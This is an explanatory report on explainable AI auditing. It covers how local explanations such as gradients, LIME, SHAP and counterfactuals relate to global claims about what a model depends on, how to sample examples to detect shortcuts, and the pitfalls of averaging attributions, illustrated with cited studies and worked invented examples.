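# How to learn what a model depends on, from per-example explanations and dataset-wide audits

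## What it means to say that a model depends on something

A machine-learning model is a function fitted to data. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns an output, such as the label "horse" or a probability of default. In modern systems the function can involve millions of interacting variables, so nobody can tell from the formula why it returns a given output. Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to find out by other means, and much of its work has been on single cases. A *local explanation* states why a model gave its output on one input, and an *explainer* is the algorithm that produces the explanation.

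Auditors usually want a *global claim*, a statement about how the model behaves over a whole population of inputs. A regulator needs one, for example, as does a hospital deciding whether to buy the model. "This classifier relies on tags to recognise horses" is a global claim, which *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) made about a real image classifier, while "The label on this photograph came from the tag in its corner" is a local explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) draws a similar line between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. It is hard to get from local explanations to a global claim. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) points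 out that it is unclear how far an explained case represents the model as a whole, and that the explanation may not hold even for a quite similar case.

### One weight everywhere, or a different reason each time

For one family of models the gap hardly exists. A linear model computes

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_px_p + b,$$

where each feature $x_j$ has a single weight $w_j$. Raise $x_j$ by one unit and the output moves by $w_j$, whichever input the auditor started from. Anyone who knows how the model responds to income for one applicant knows it for all of them.

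Even in a linear model, the credit a feature gets varies from one output to another. When the features are independent, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives that credit as $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. So an applicant with exactly average income gets zero credit for income, even if the model weighs income heavily.

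A nonlinear model can respond differently to the same feature in different parts of the input space. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with a toy problem in which the points of one class fill a triangle. Over the whole dataset the two coordinates matter equally. Near the hypotenuse and the corners both contribute to the classification, but along each of the other two edges a single coordinate determines it almost entirely. In the paper's experiment with iris flowers, the classifier separates *Iris versicolor* from two other species, and the explanations for "not versicolor" point in opposite directions because *setosa* has smaller petals than versicolor and *virginica* has larger ones. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that a neural network responds to the wheelhouse in some photographs of ships and to the sails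 or the bow in others, while the average over all the images highlights the centre of the picture.

An invented loan model shows the same thing and is easy to check by hand. It approves everyone who earns £45,000 or more and refuses everyone who earns less than £30,000. Between those limits, it approves applicants unless they live in a flagged postcode. The application form also asks for age, which the model ignores. If a quarter of applicants fall in the middle band, the postcode determines the decision for only that quarter.

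### Four kinds of local explanation

The gradient, the oldest of the common explainers, measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes by a tiny amount. Baehrens and colleagues define the explanation of a prediction as the list of these slopes at that input. The sign of each slope gives the direction of the effect, and its size gives the strength. An explanation that scores each input feature's contribution to the output is an *attribution*. An image gets one score per pixel, and a picture of those scores is a *heatmap*. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced gradient heatmaps for neural networks that classify photographs. But gradients measure only the effect of tiny changes. The loan model's decision changes only when a feature crosses a limit, so at an income of £60,000 the gradient for income is zero, even though income alone secured the loan.

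LIME makes larger changes to the input. It generates many altered copies, by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, with copies that resemble the original counting more. The linear model's weights are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, warn that a good fit around one input does not imply a good fit elsewhere, since features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa.

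Shapley-based attributions use a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. A feature's score is the change in the output when its value is added to the values already known, averaged over every order of adding the features.

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would have flipped the output, and gives no scores. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed these explanations for people subject to automated decisions. In its example, an applicant learns that the bank refused her a loan at an income of £30,000 a year and would have granted it at £45,000. If she lives in a flagged postcode, that statement would be true of the invented model too. It would also be true that she would have got the loan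 at £30,000 with an address outside the flagged postcodes. The paper recommends offering several counterfactuals for this reason. It also concedes that counterfactuals do not supply the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for fairness or racial bias, which are properties of the system as a whole.

Work on logical explanations defines precisely how local and global explanations differ. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) calls a set of features a local sufficient reason for an output if fixing those features at their present values keeps the output the same whatever values the other features take. The set is a global sufficient reason only if this holds at every possible input. Income is a sufficient reason for approving the applicant on £60,000 but not for refusing the one on £30,000, because postcode also matters at that income. The smallest global sufficient reason is therefore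 income and postcode together. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives a similar loan example, in which income may adequately explain one applicant's result but have low global relevance if the model's outcomes depend on how features interact.

### Four global claims

"The model relies on postcode" can mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. In this report, a model *depends* (or *relies*) on a feature if changing that feature while holding everything else fixed changes the model's output.

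The weakest claim of dependence is that the model uses postcode on some inputs. A single pair of inputs can prove this. If the decision on the £30,000 application changes when only its postcode is switched from flagged to unflagged, the claim is true. A high attribution for postcode only suggests that such a pair exists.

A prevalence claim states the share of cases in which a feature affects the output, such as "postcode affects the decision for 25% of applicants". The auditor has to name the population, because the figure depends on both the model and the applicants. If a private bank used the same model and hardly any of its applicants earned under £45,000, the prevalence there would be near zero. If the output is a score rather than a yes or no, the auditor must also decide how large a change counts as an effect.

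A ranking claim, such as "income matters more than postcode", needs a common scale for comparing features. If any change to a feature is allowed, changing income can flip the decision for every applicant, and changing postcode can flip it for only a quarter of them. If incomes may move by no more than £1,000, income can flip the decision only for applicants close to a limit, and postcode may well rank higher. Both rankings are correct for the changes they allow. For this reason, *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) stresses that importance measures differ in what their results mean, so the question must determine the choice of measure.

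Absence is the claim that the model does not use the feature at all, and often it is the one a bank most wants to make. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, write it as a condition on the whole function: there must be some $g$ that never sees feature $j$ and satisfies

$$f(x) = g(x_{-j}) \quad \text{for all } x,$$

where $x_{-j}$ stands for all the other features. The words "for all" make this the hardest of the four. One counterexample refutes it, and no number of agreeable cases proves it, because the dependence may sit in a corner of the input space that nobody has looked at. Raskutti and colleagues show that, under smoothness conditions, absence everywhere implies absence in the neighbourhood of any given input, which in turn implies a zero gradient there. The implications do not run backwards. An auditor who took gradients of the loan model for a thousand applicants,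 none of them exactly at a limit, would find zero for income every time.

A zero score from a more elaborate explainer doesn't prove that a model ignores a feature either. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up the slopes along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, can return zero because positive and negative stretches cancel. Shapley scores can cancel in a similar way across different sets of known features, though Raskutti and colleagues note that nobody has established how often this happens in practice. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a stronger result for attribution methods whose scores add up to the output's difference from a baseline and whose explanation of a sum of models is the sum of the explanations of each model. For any input, any score for a feature, and any pattern of response to that feature near the input, some model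 in the class under study has both that score and that response. A zero score alone is therefore compatible with strong dependence on the feature near that input.

If the bank never gives the model a column for age, the model cannot depend on that column. The remaining question is whether other columns carry the same information.

### Three questions about one feature

That dispute is about something other than dependence, and conflating the two causes much confusion. An auditor can ask three questions about a feature: whether the model's output changes with it, whether the model would be less accurate without it, and whether it predicts the outcome in the world, which here means whether real borrowers with that feature default more often. Three invented columns in the bank's file show how the answers can differ.

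| Column | Does the output change when only this column changes? | Does this model's accuracy fall when the column is scrambled? | Does the column predict default among borrowers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random reference number that training happened to pick up | Yes | No | No |
| One of two identical income columns that the model averages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Age, which the model ignores, if younger borrowers default more | No | No | Yes |

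A standard measure for the middle question comes from Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018). *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* defines a model's reliance on a feature as its expected error after scrambling that feature, divided by its ordinary expected error. To scramble a feature, each case is given the value from another, randomly chosen case. A ratio of 2 means the error doubles, and a ratio of 1 means it stays the same. The reference number has a ratio of exactly 1 on fresh data, because it is unrelated to everything else in the file and scrambling it leaves the file statistically the same. Individual decisions still change with the reference number, so an applicant could be refused because of it and would have good reason to object.

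The duplicated income column comes from an example by Raskutti and colleagues, with the function $f(x_1,x_2)=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$ and data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. Changing $x_1$ from 0 to 2 while $x_2$ stays at 0 moves the output from 0 to 1, so the model depends on $x_1$. Scrambling $x_1$ also makes its predictions worse. Yet a model given only $x_2$ would predict just as well. "Accuracy needs the feature" can therefore refer either to this model's accuracy or to the best accuracy attainable without the feature. An auditor who drops a column, retrains and sees no loss has learned about the best attainable accuracy, but nothing certain about the model in use.

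The example also shows a problem with the definition of dependence. Changing one feature while holding the rest fixed can create many impossible cases, such as an applicant whose two income columns disagree. Some researchers have objected to the interventional version of Shapley attribution on these grounds, because it fills in the features not yet known without regard to their correlation with the known ones. The observational version respects the correlations, but as a result it gives credit to features that the model never uses.

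Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that interventional and observational scores suit different questions. Using US health survey data on 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The interventional score for body mass index was zero, while the observational score was not, because body mass index correlates with features the model does use.

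Chen and colleagues took a model of loan defaults and changed each hypothetical applicant's top-ranked features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster under the interventional ranking than under the observational one, as expected if the interventional ranking tracks what changes the output. In a third experiment, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking recovered more of the true genes. For an audit of a particular model, the interventional approach seems clearly right, provided the auditor says whether the claim covers impossible inputs.

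Observational scores still have one use in auditing, which is that they can reveal when a model's decisions vary with an attribute that isn't among its inputs. A model with no column for sex, for example, can produce decisions that vary with sex because other columns correlate with it. The scores detect this association, but they don't show whether changing the attribute would *cause* a different outcome in the world, a question Raskutti and colleagues treat separately from prediction.

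An auditor cannot infer which features a model uses from how well it predicts. Fisher and colleagues emphasise that many models may fit the same data almost equally well while relying on entirely different features.

### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is reliance on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but is not a valid reason for it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts by their effects, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Relying on a shortcut is also called Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses three names in its title for what is largely one problem.

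Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the messages held back from training. A LIME explanation of one message gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word predicted the label within that archive, so testing on more messages from the same archive could not expose the problem.

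*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) reports that even foundation models, very large models trained on vast and varied data, remain vulnerable to shortcuts. But a suspicious correlation in the training data does not show that a model exploits it. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, first looks for attributes that correlate with a label in the data, then tests which of them the trained model relies on, since it may rely on only some. Similarly, an auditor who finds that past defaults cluster in certain postcodes still has to check whether the model's decisions change with the postcode.

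## Choosing which examples to explain, and how many

Suppose the bank's auditor explains fifty loan decisions and finds no sign that postcode mattered in any of them. Her conclusions depend on how she picked the fifty. The inputs an auditor examines are the *audit sample*, and she hopes to catch a *strategy*, a way of reaching the output that the model uses on some group of inputs. The invented loan model checks postcodes for a quarter of applicants, so a random sample of fifty would miss that group entirely in fewer than one in a million audits. At the private bank, where the same strategy might affect one applicant in a hundred, a sample of the same size would miss the group in 61% of audits.

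### The chance of missing a strategy

If a model uses a strategy on a share $p$ of inputs, one random example misses it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent examples all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

| Share of inputs | Chance that 10 examples miss it | Chance that 50 miss it | Examples needed to get below 5% | The same, if the reviewer notices it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
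| 20% | 11% | under 0.01% | 14 | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The top row resembles a real case. Hinns and Martens (2025) note in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that about 20% of the horse photographs in the PASCAL VOC training data carry a watermark, which Lapuschkin and colleagues found their classifier using. Someone who looked at ten random horse photographs would have an 11% chance of seeing no watermark.

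Setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An auditor who has seen no instance of a strategy in $n$ random examples can say, with 95% confidence, that it occurs on at most about $3/n$ of inputs. If none of fifty explanations shows the strategy, it could still affect about 6% of applicants, or 6,000 people a year at a bank that receives 100,000 applications.

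The rule covers one strategy at a time. If a model has ten separate shortcuts, each used on 1% of inputs, 299 examples will probably include cases of most of them, but the chance of missing at least one is about 40%. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 528 examples.

This assumes that the reviewer recognises the strategy whenever it occurs in the sample. If she recognises it only a fraction $r$ of the time, $pr$ replaces $p$ and the bound becomes $3/(rn)$. She may miss it because of the explainer. Hinns and Martens warn that explanations do not necessarily reveal a shortcut in every instance, even when the model uses it consistently. For some strategies $r$ is zero, and then no sample is large enough. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". An explainer that works by greying out patches of the image cannot show that the label depends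 on the tone, because the tone is in every patch.

The reviewer may also overlook what the explanation shows. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The researchers deliberately trained a classifier to call an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture and a husky if there wasn't. After seeing ten predictions without explanations, 12 students named snow as a possible cue, and after seeing the explanations, 25 did. Two students still missed it, although snow or a light background decided every prediction. A cue that matters in one picture out of a hundred must be harder to spot, so the recognition rate in a real audit is probably lower than 25 out of 27. An auditor can estimate her own rate by mixing in explanations from a model with a planted shortcut.

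Software can do some of the work of reading heatmaps. Hinns and Martens use a second model to divide each image into named parts, such as "eyes" or "watermark", and record how much of the heatmap's score falls on each part. For three ImageNet classes, they asked ChatGPT for twelve parts typical of each class and then edited the lists. This method makes it practical to examine far more images, but a shortcut that is not on the list cannot appear in the results under its own name.

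The figures also hold only for the population the auditor sampled. Hinns and Martens chose a hundred images for each of those three classes and discarded any that were mislabelled or ambiguous, or in which another subject overshadowed the main one. The resulting profiles are easier to read, but they do not cover the discarded images, where a classifier may well rely on other cues.

Even a complete dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the inputs a model could receive. Thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion different inputs, of which 10,000 records cover less than a thousandth of one per cent. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* argues that an explanation fitted to such sparse data may miss interactions between features that appear only across a larger part of the input space. Its method instead draws each feature's value independently and queries the model on the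 resulting cases. These can include combinations missing from the dataset, but the conclusions then describe an artificial population in which the features are unrelated, so that pensioners, for example, are no older than anyone else on average.

### What each way of sampling can support

A simple random sample is the only common design that lets an auditor estimate a strategy's prevalence directly from the sample. If 10 of 50 randomly chosen explanations show the strategy, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 34%. However, most of the sample will be ordinary cases.

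Stratified sampling divides the population into groups and draws at random within each. It helps a lot when the auditor can guess where a strategy might be. Suppose horses make up 5% of a photo collection and the model relies on a tag in a fifth of the horse pictures, or 1% of the collection. An auditor who draws ten pictures from the whole collection will miss the strategy 90% of the time, compared with 11% for ten pictures of horses. The rule of three then applies within each group. If twenty examples from each of five classes are all clean, the upper bound on the strategy's frequency is about 15% within any one class, whereas a hundred clean examples drawn from the whole population give an upper bound of 3% overall.

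To get an overall prevalence from a stratified sample, the auditor has to weight each group's result by the group's true share of the population:

$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h,$$

where $W_h$ is the share of group $h$ and $\hat p_h$ is the prevalence found in it. Leaving out the weights can distort the picture badly. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, showed people sixteen loan requests, four for each combination of predicted and actual outcome. The model was right 83% of the time on its validation data, so wrong predictions made up half of the display but only about a sixth of cases. Had someone found a pattern in four of the eight wrong predictions and in none of the right ones, the raw share would have been 25% and the weighted estimate 8.5%.

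Some auditors look only at the model's mistakes. This is an efficient way to learn why a model fails, and it can expose a shortcut, because mistakes are often cases where the cue points to the wrong answer. In the husky experiment, the two wrong predictions were a husky on snow and a wolf without it, which is probably why 12 students suspected snow before seeing any explanation. But a shortcut gives the right answer on most of the data it came from. An auditor who read only the newsgroup classifier's mistakes would have skipped nearly all the messages on which "Posting" led it to the right answer, and could have drawn conclusions only about the mistakes. Inputs chosen because they most strongly activate some part of a network are similarly limited, because they show only extreme cases.

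### Picking examples for coverage

A reviewer with time for only ten explanations may prefer ten different ones to ten random ones. Ribeiro and colleagues designed a procedure for this, *submodular pick*, and published it together with LIME. It starts by explaining every example in a pool of $n$. The explanations go into a matrix $W$ with a row for each example and a column for each feature, where $W_{ij}$ is the size of feature $j$'s weight in the explanation of example $i$, without its sign. Each feature then gets an overall importance,

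$$I_j = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}},$$

so that a feature counts for more if it helps to explain many examples. The coverage of a set $V$ of examples is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\left[\text{some } i \in V \text{ has } W_{ij} > 0\right] I_j.$$

A feature counts once toward coverage, however many of the chosen examples contain it. Finding the set of a given size with the highest coverage is too slow for large pools, so a greedy algorithm adds the example that raises coverage most at each step. An example never adds more coverage to a set than it would to a subset of that set, a property called submodularity. This guarantees that the greedy algorithm reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

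In an invented archive of 1,000 messages, every explanation consists of one word with a weight of 1. The word is "Posting" for 900 messages, "God" for 80 and the name of a frequent poster for 20. The words' importances are 30, 8.9 and 4.5, respectively. With a budget of three, the algorithm first picks any one of the "Posting" messages. The other 899 would add nothing, so it next picks a "God" message and then one with the name. The reader sees each word once, although the words account for 90%, 8% and 2% of the archive.

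A set chosen this way cannot be used to estimate prevalence, because the procedure deliberately discards the repeats that such an estimate must count. The matrix still contains the counts, and an auditor can report them next to the chosen examples if the pool was a random sample.

Because the matrix drops signs, the formula also treats the word "not" as covered by one example, even if "not" pushes some reviews towards a positive verdict and others towards a negative one. For images, a column does not mean the same thing from one example to the next, because the third patch of one photograph is unrelated to the third patch of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing patches by a property such as colour, but leave the problem open.

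Their user study tested whether the selected messages help people find the better of two models, the original newsgroup classifier and a version trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words. The original was more accurate on held-back newsgroup messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on 1,638 web pages about Christianity and atheism (57.3% against 69.0%), so anyone going by accuracy on the newsgroup messages would have chosen the wrong one. For each setting, 100 workers recruited online saw explanations of six messages, each explanation showing up to six words, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly whichever way the researchers selected the messages, and submodular pick did clearly better than random selection.

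In a second experiment, workers saw ten explained messages in each of three rounds and struck out words they thought a classifier should ignore. Those who saw submodular picks removed 200 words on average, against 157 for those who saw random picks, and their retrained classifiers did better on the web pages. This is good evidence that coverage helps people find faults when time is short. But the faults were common, and no one in either experiment was asked how widespread they were.

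Later methods define coverage over cases instead of features. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, treat each local explanation $g_i$ as a small model that can also make predictions for other cases. A set $S$ of explanations covers a case if at least one of them comes within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the original model's output $f(x_j)$ there:

$$C(S,\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\big\{\,j : \min_{i\in S} \ell\big(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)\big) \le \varepsilon \,\big\}\Big|,$$

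where $\ell$ measures the error. For many of their problems, five explanations could stand in for hundreds. Coverage of this kind is a share of cases, which makes it far more informative than a count of features. But a strategy that operates on 1% of cases can add at most one percentage point to it, so an algorithm that maximises coverage has little reason to keep the explanation that would reveal it. The auditor should therefore read the cases that the chosen set leaves uncovered. Seppäläinen and colleagues themselves suggest treating a new case that no retained explanation fits as a possible outlier.

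Some methods combine random sampling with a coverage pick. *L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) explains classifiers of time series such as heart traces. It draws the same number of examples at random from each class, explains them all, and then applies a version of submodular pick. The pick cannot recover a strategy that the random draw missed. The $n$ for calculating what such an audit could have overlooked is the size of the random draw, but only if a person or program examined all of those explanations, not just the few finally picked.

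### What people infer from a few explanations

People who read a few explanations tend to form a view of the whole model, and several studies have measured how accurate that view is. In one, Chromik and colleagues showed sixteen loan requests, with Shapley-based scores for each, to 40 supervised participants and 107 unsupervised crowd workers. Participants could also call up further sets of sixteen and try out hypothetical applicants. They then answered eight questions about what the model would predict for new applicants. The supervised group got 2.85 right on average and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After seeing their results, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the crowd workers rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. Six people thought aloud as they worked, and some of them said it was hard to tell when to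 generalise from an unusual case.

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) measured the overreach more directly. They asked 26 students with some machine-learning training to predict a model's output on new cases, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. One model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After seeing a single LIME explanation, participants made a prediction for 89.2% of new cases and were right on 68.3% of those. For another model, which answered questions about a photograph, one LIME explanation raised the share of questions on which participants made a prediction from 39.8% to 71.5%, but their accuracy on those questions fell from 61.5% to 57.5%. More explanations did not reliably help either. On a model that predicted reoffending, accuracy fell from 98.1% after one LIME explanation to 72.9% after two.

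Interviews in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) suggest a reason. Participants took a trend they had seen for one applicant and applied it to others, because they assumed the model responded to a feature in the same way for everybody. This assumption holds for a linear model but not for any model with more than one strategy.

People also read too much into explanations that are entirely accurate. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) used two models simple enough to guarantee faithful explanations, and asked 200 people whether statements about them were true, false or impossible to infer. One kind of explanation showed how a patient's predicted risk changed with two of their measurements, and 85% of participants answered correctly about what it displayed. Far fewer recognised that they could not infer from it whether those two measurements were the most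 influential. Across four kinds of explanation, the highest accuracy on such impossible-to-infer statements was 39%, barely above the third expected from guessing. For two of the four kinds, people who got these statements wrong were significantly more confident than those who got them right.

These studies have weaknesses. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that 88.2% of the user studies it reviewed did not justify their number of participants, and that some drew conclusions about people in general. The participants in the studies above were mostly students and crowd workers, and a professional auditor might do better. Still, participants erred in the same direction across these studies, even students with machine-learning training.

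Bad explanations can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people studied five explained images at a time, then predicted a classifier's output on seven new ones. Uninformative explanations made their predictions worse.

One remedy is to state where an explanation applies. An *anchor* is a rule that gives conditions under which the model produces the same output with high probability, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. For a classifier of film reviews, the rule might be that any review containing both "not" and "bad" is classified as positive. After seeing one anchor for the income model, participants made predictions for only 43.1% of new cases, but all of those predictions were correct. Anchors need more conditions for inputs near a decision boundary, which makes them less widely applicable. The anchor for one man whom the model narrowly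 predicted to earn more than $50,000 had nine conditions, including his age band, occupation, race and schooling, so it applied to very few other people.

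## Averaging attributions into one ranking

An auditor without time to read a thousand explanations can have a computer generate them and average each feature's scores. The average is the feature's *aggregate attribution*, and sorting the features by it gives one ranking for the whole model. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers who had used explanation software. All ten used such rankings, for example to check that a model relied on sensible features or to describe it to colleagues. Nine had used SHAP, the Shapley-based explainer that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017.

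### From one prediction to an average

To score features, SHAP needs a figure for what the model would return on partial information. Let $S$ be the set of features whose values are known. The interventional version keeps the input's own values for $S$ and fills in the others from randomly chosen members of the population:

$$v_S(x) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{S^c})\big],$$

where $S^c$ stands for the features outside $S$. The observational version fills in the others only from cases that match the input on the known features:

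$$v_S^{\text{obs}}(x) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

With either version, the SHAP value of feature $i$ in a model with $d$ features is

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v_{S\cup\{i\}}(x) - v_S(x)\big).$$

The last bracket is the change in the expected output when feature $i$ is added to the known features, and the weights make every order of adding the features count equally. The scores of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output on this example and its average output.

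Only the observational version can credit a feature that the model never uses, as Chen and colleagues found with body mass index. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, note that the original SHAP paper used the observational version. SHAP's developers later favoured the interventional one for its causal interpretation, and the most common software packages use it too. It is also easier to compute because it doesn't require finding cases that match the input.

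The usual recipe takes the SHAP values for $n$ inputs, drops the signs and averages:

$$\bar\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big|\phi_i(x^{(k)})\big|.$$

*Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) follows this procedure for three models, using data held back from training, then merges the results into a consensus ranking. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, list ten recent uses of these averages in science. One research group used them to pick the top 20 of 48 variables in a model of physiological age, and another to pick four of 32 in a study of wastewater treatment.

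The average measures how far a feature moves the model's output, whether or not this makes the output more accurate. The random reference number in the bank's file, which affects decisions but predicts nothing, would therefore get a positive score. SAGE and permutation importance instead measure a feature's effect on accuracy.

### Why the sign has to go, and what goes with it

Take the function $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$, where each feature is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. If neither feature is known, the expected output is 0. It is still 0 if only one is known, because the other is as likely to be $+1$ as $-1$. With both known, the output is $x_1x_2$. The SHAP value of $x_1$ averages over the two possible orders:

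$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(x_1x_2 - 0) = \tfrac12 x_1x_2.$$

This is $+0.5$ for half the inputs and $-0.5$ for the other half, so the signed average is 0. An auditor who used the signed average would conclude that neither feature mattered, although flipping $x_1$ always flips the output. The average of the absolute values is 0.5.

Dropping the signs creates a different problem, because it gives $f$ the same ranking and scores as $g(x_1,x_2) = \tfrac12x_1 + \tfrac12x_2$. In $g$, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is $\tfrac12x_1$, and its absolute value also averages 0.5. But raising $x_1$ always raises the output of $g$, whereas its effect on the output of $f$ depends entirely on $x_2$.

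The average also hides how a feature's influence is spread over the inputs. Consider two invented models that recognise horses in 1,000 photographs:

- Model A gives the horse a score of 0.9 and the source tag a score of 0 on 800 images. On the other 200 it gives the horse 0.1 and the tag 0.8.
- Model B gives the horse 0.74 and the tag 0.16 on every image.

Model A's average is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$ for the horse and $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ for the tag, the same as model B's averages.

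Suppose that the scores add up to the output, that erasing the tag subtracts its score, and that the models answer "horse" whenever the output exceeds 0.5. Erasing the tags lowers model A's output from 0.9 to 0.1 on 200 images, so it no longer recognises a fifth of the horses. Model B's output falls to 0.74 on every image, so it still recognises them all. The auditor could not see this difference in a bar chart of the averages.

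### Ranking by more than the mean

Okeson and colleagues propose showing developers several rankings side by side. Besides the mean absolute value, they use the range of a feature's scores, the "typical range" from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and the share of cases in which the feature is among the three most influential. Each of the two horse models has only two features, so the last statistic becomes the share of cases in which a feature is the most influential. For the tag, the statistics are as follows.

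| Summary of the tag's scores | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Range | 0.80 | 0 |
| Typical range | 0.80 | 0 |
| Share of images on which the tag outscores the horse | 20% | 0% |

If model A used the tag on only 40 of the 1,000 images, the typical range would drop to zero because it excludes the top 5% of scores. The full range would still be 0.80, but a single odd photograph could also produce that value.

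The choice of summary also matters for real models. Okeson and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, ahead of weekly working hours (0.73 against 0.43), but it was among the three most influential features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extreme losses. In a second model, which predicted the risk of death from health survey data, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count had a large typical range. This suggests that the white cell count matters for a sizeable group of people, while the red cell count may matter only for a few outliers.

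Seven of the ten developers returned for another interview. They first studied a model using the usual ranking and detailed plots of each feature's scores, and then studied the same model using the three extra rankings. At both stages the interviewer asked them what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-specialist, and how they would begin to debug it. Five discussed looking for features whose positions differed across the rankings and finding out why. One developer used the new rankings to find a group of patients with diastolic blood pressures below 20, which is implausibly low and probably reflects missing or mistyped values.

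The extra rankings also made participants less certain of what they had said at first. Okeson and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted to reduce overconfidence. Much of the information had been in the detailed plots from the start, but participants had still based their account of the model on the top three to five features in the ranking. However, the study had only seven participants, who all saw the material in the same order, and it did not test whether their revised accounts were more accurate. Participants also worried that comparing four rankings would take too long in ordinary work.

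### Averaging LIME explanations

Averages are harder to justify for LIME, because each explanation is a separate linear fit. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that the size of a weight depends on how many features the explanation has and on the prediction it approximates. A weight of 0.3 may therefore mean different things in different documents.

They compared three ways of combining the weights. One was the importance score from submodular pick, which grows with every occurrence, so words like "the" and "and" can rank high even if their weight is tiny each time. The *average importance* instead divides the sum of absolute weights by the number of documents in which the word has any weight. The *homogeneity-weighted importance* starts from the submodular-pick score $I_j$ and marks down words whose weight is spread over many classes:

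$$I^H_j = \left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) I_j.$$

Here $H_j$ is the entropy of the word's importance across the classes. It is zero if all the importance belongs to one class and highest if every class has an equal share.

To test the rankings, van der Linden and colleagues deleted words from each document in order of global importance and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They used a sentiment classifier (85% accuracy) for 3,000 sentences from review sites and a topic classifier (around 75% accuracy) for about 20,000 newsgroup posts on 20 topics. As a baseline, they deleted words at random.

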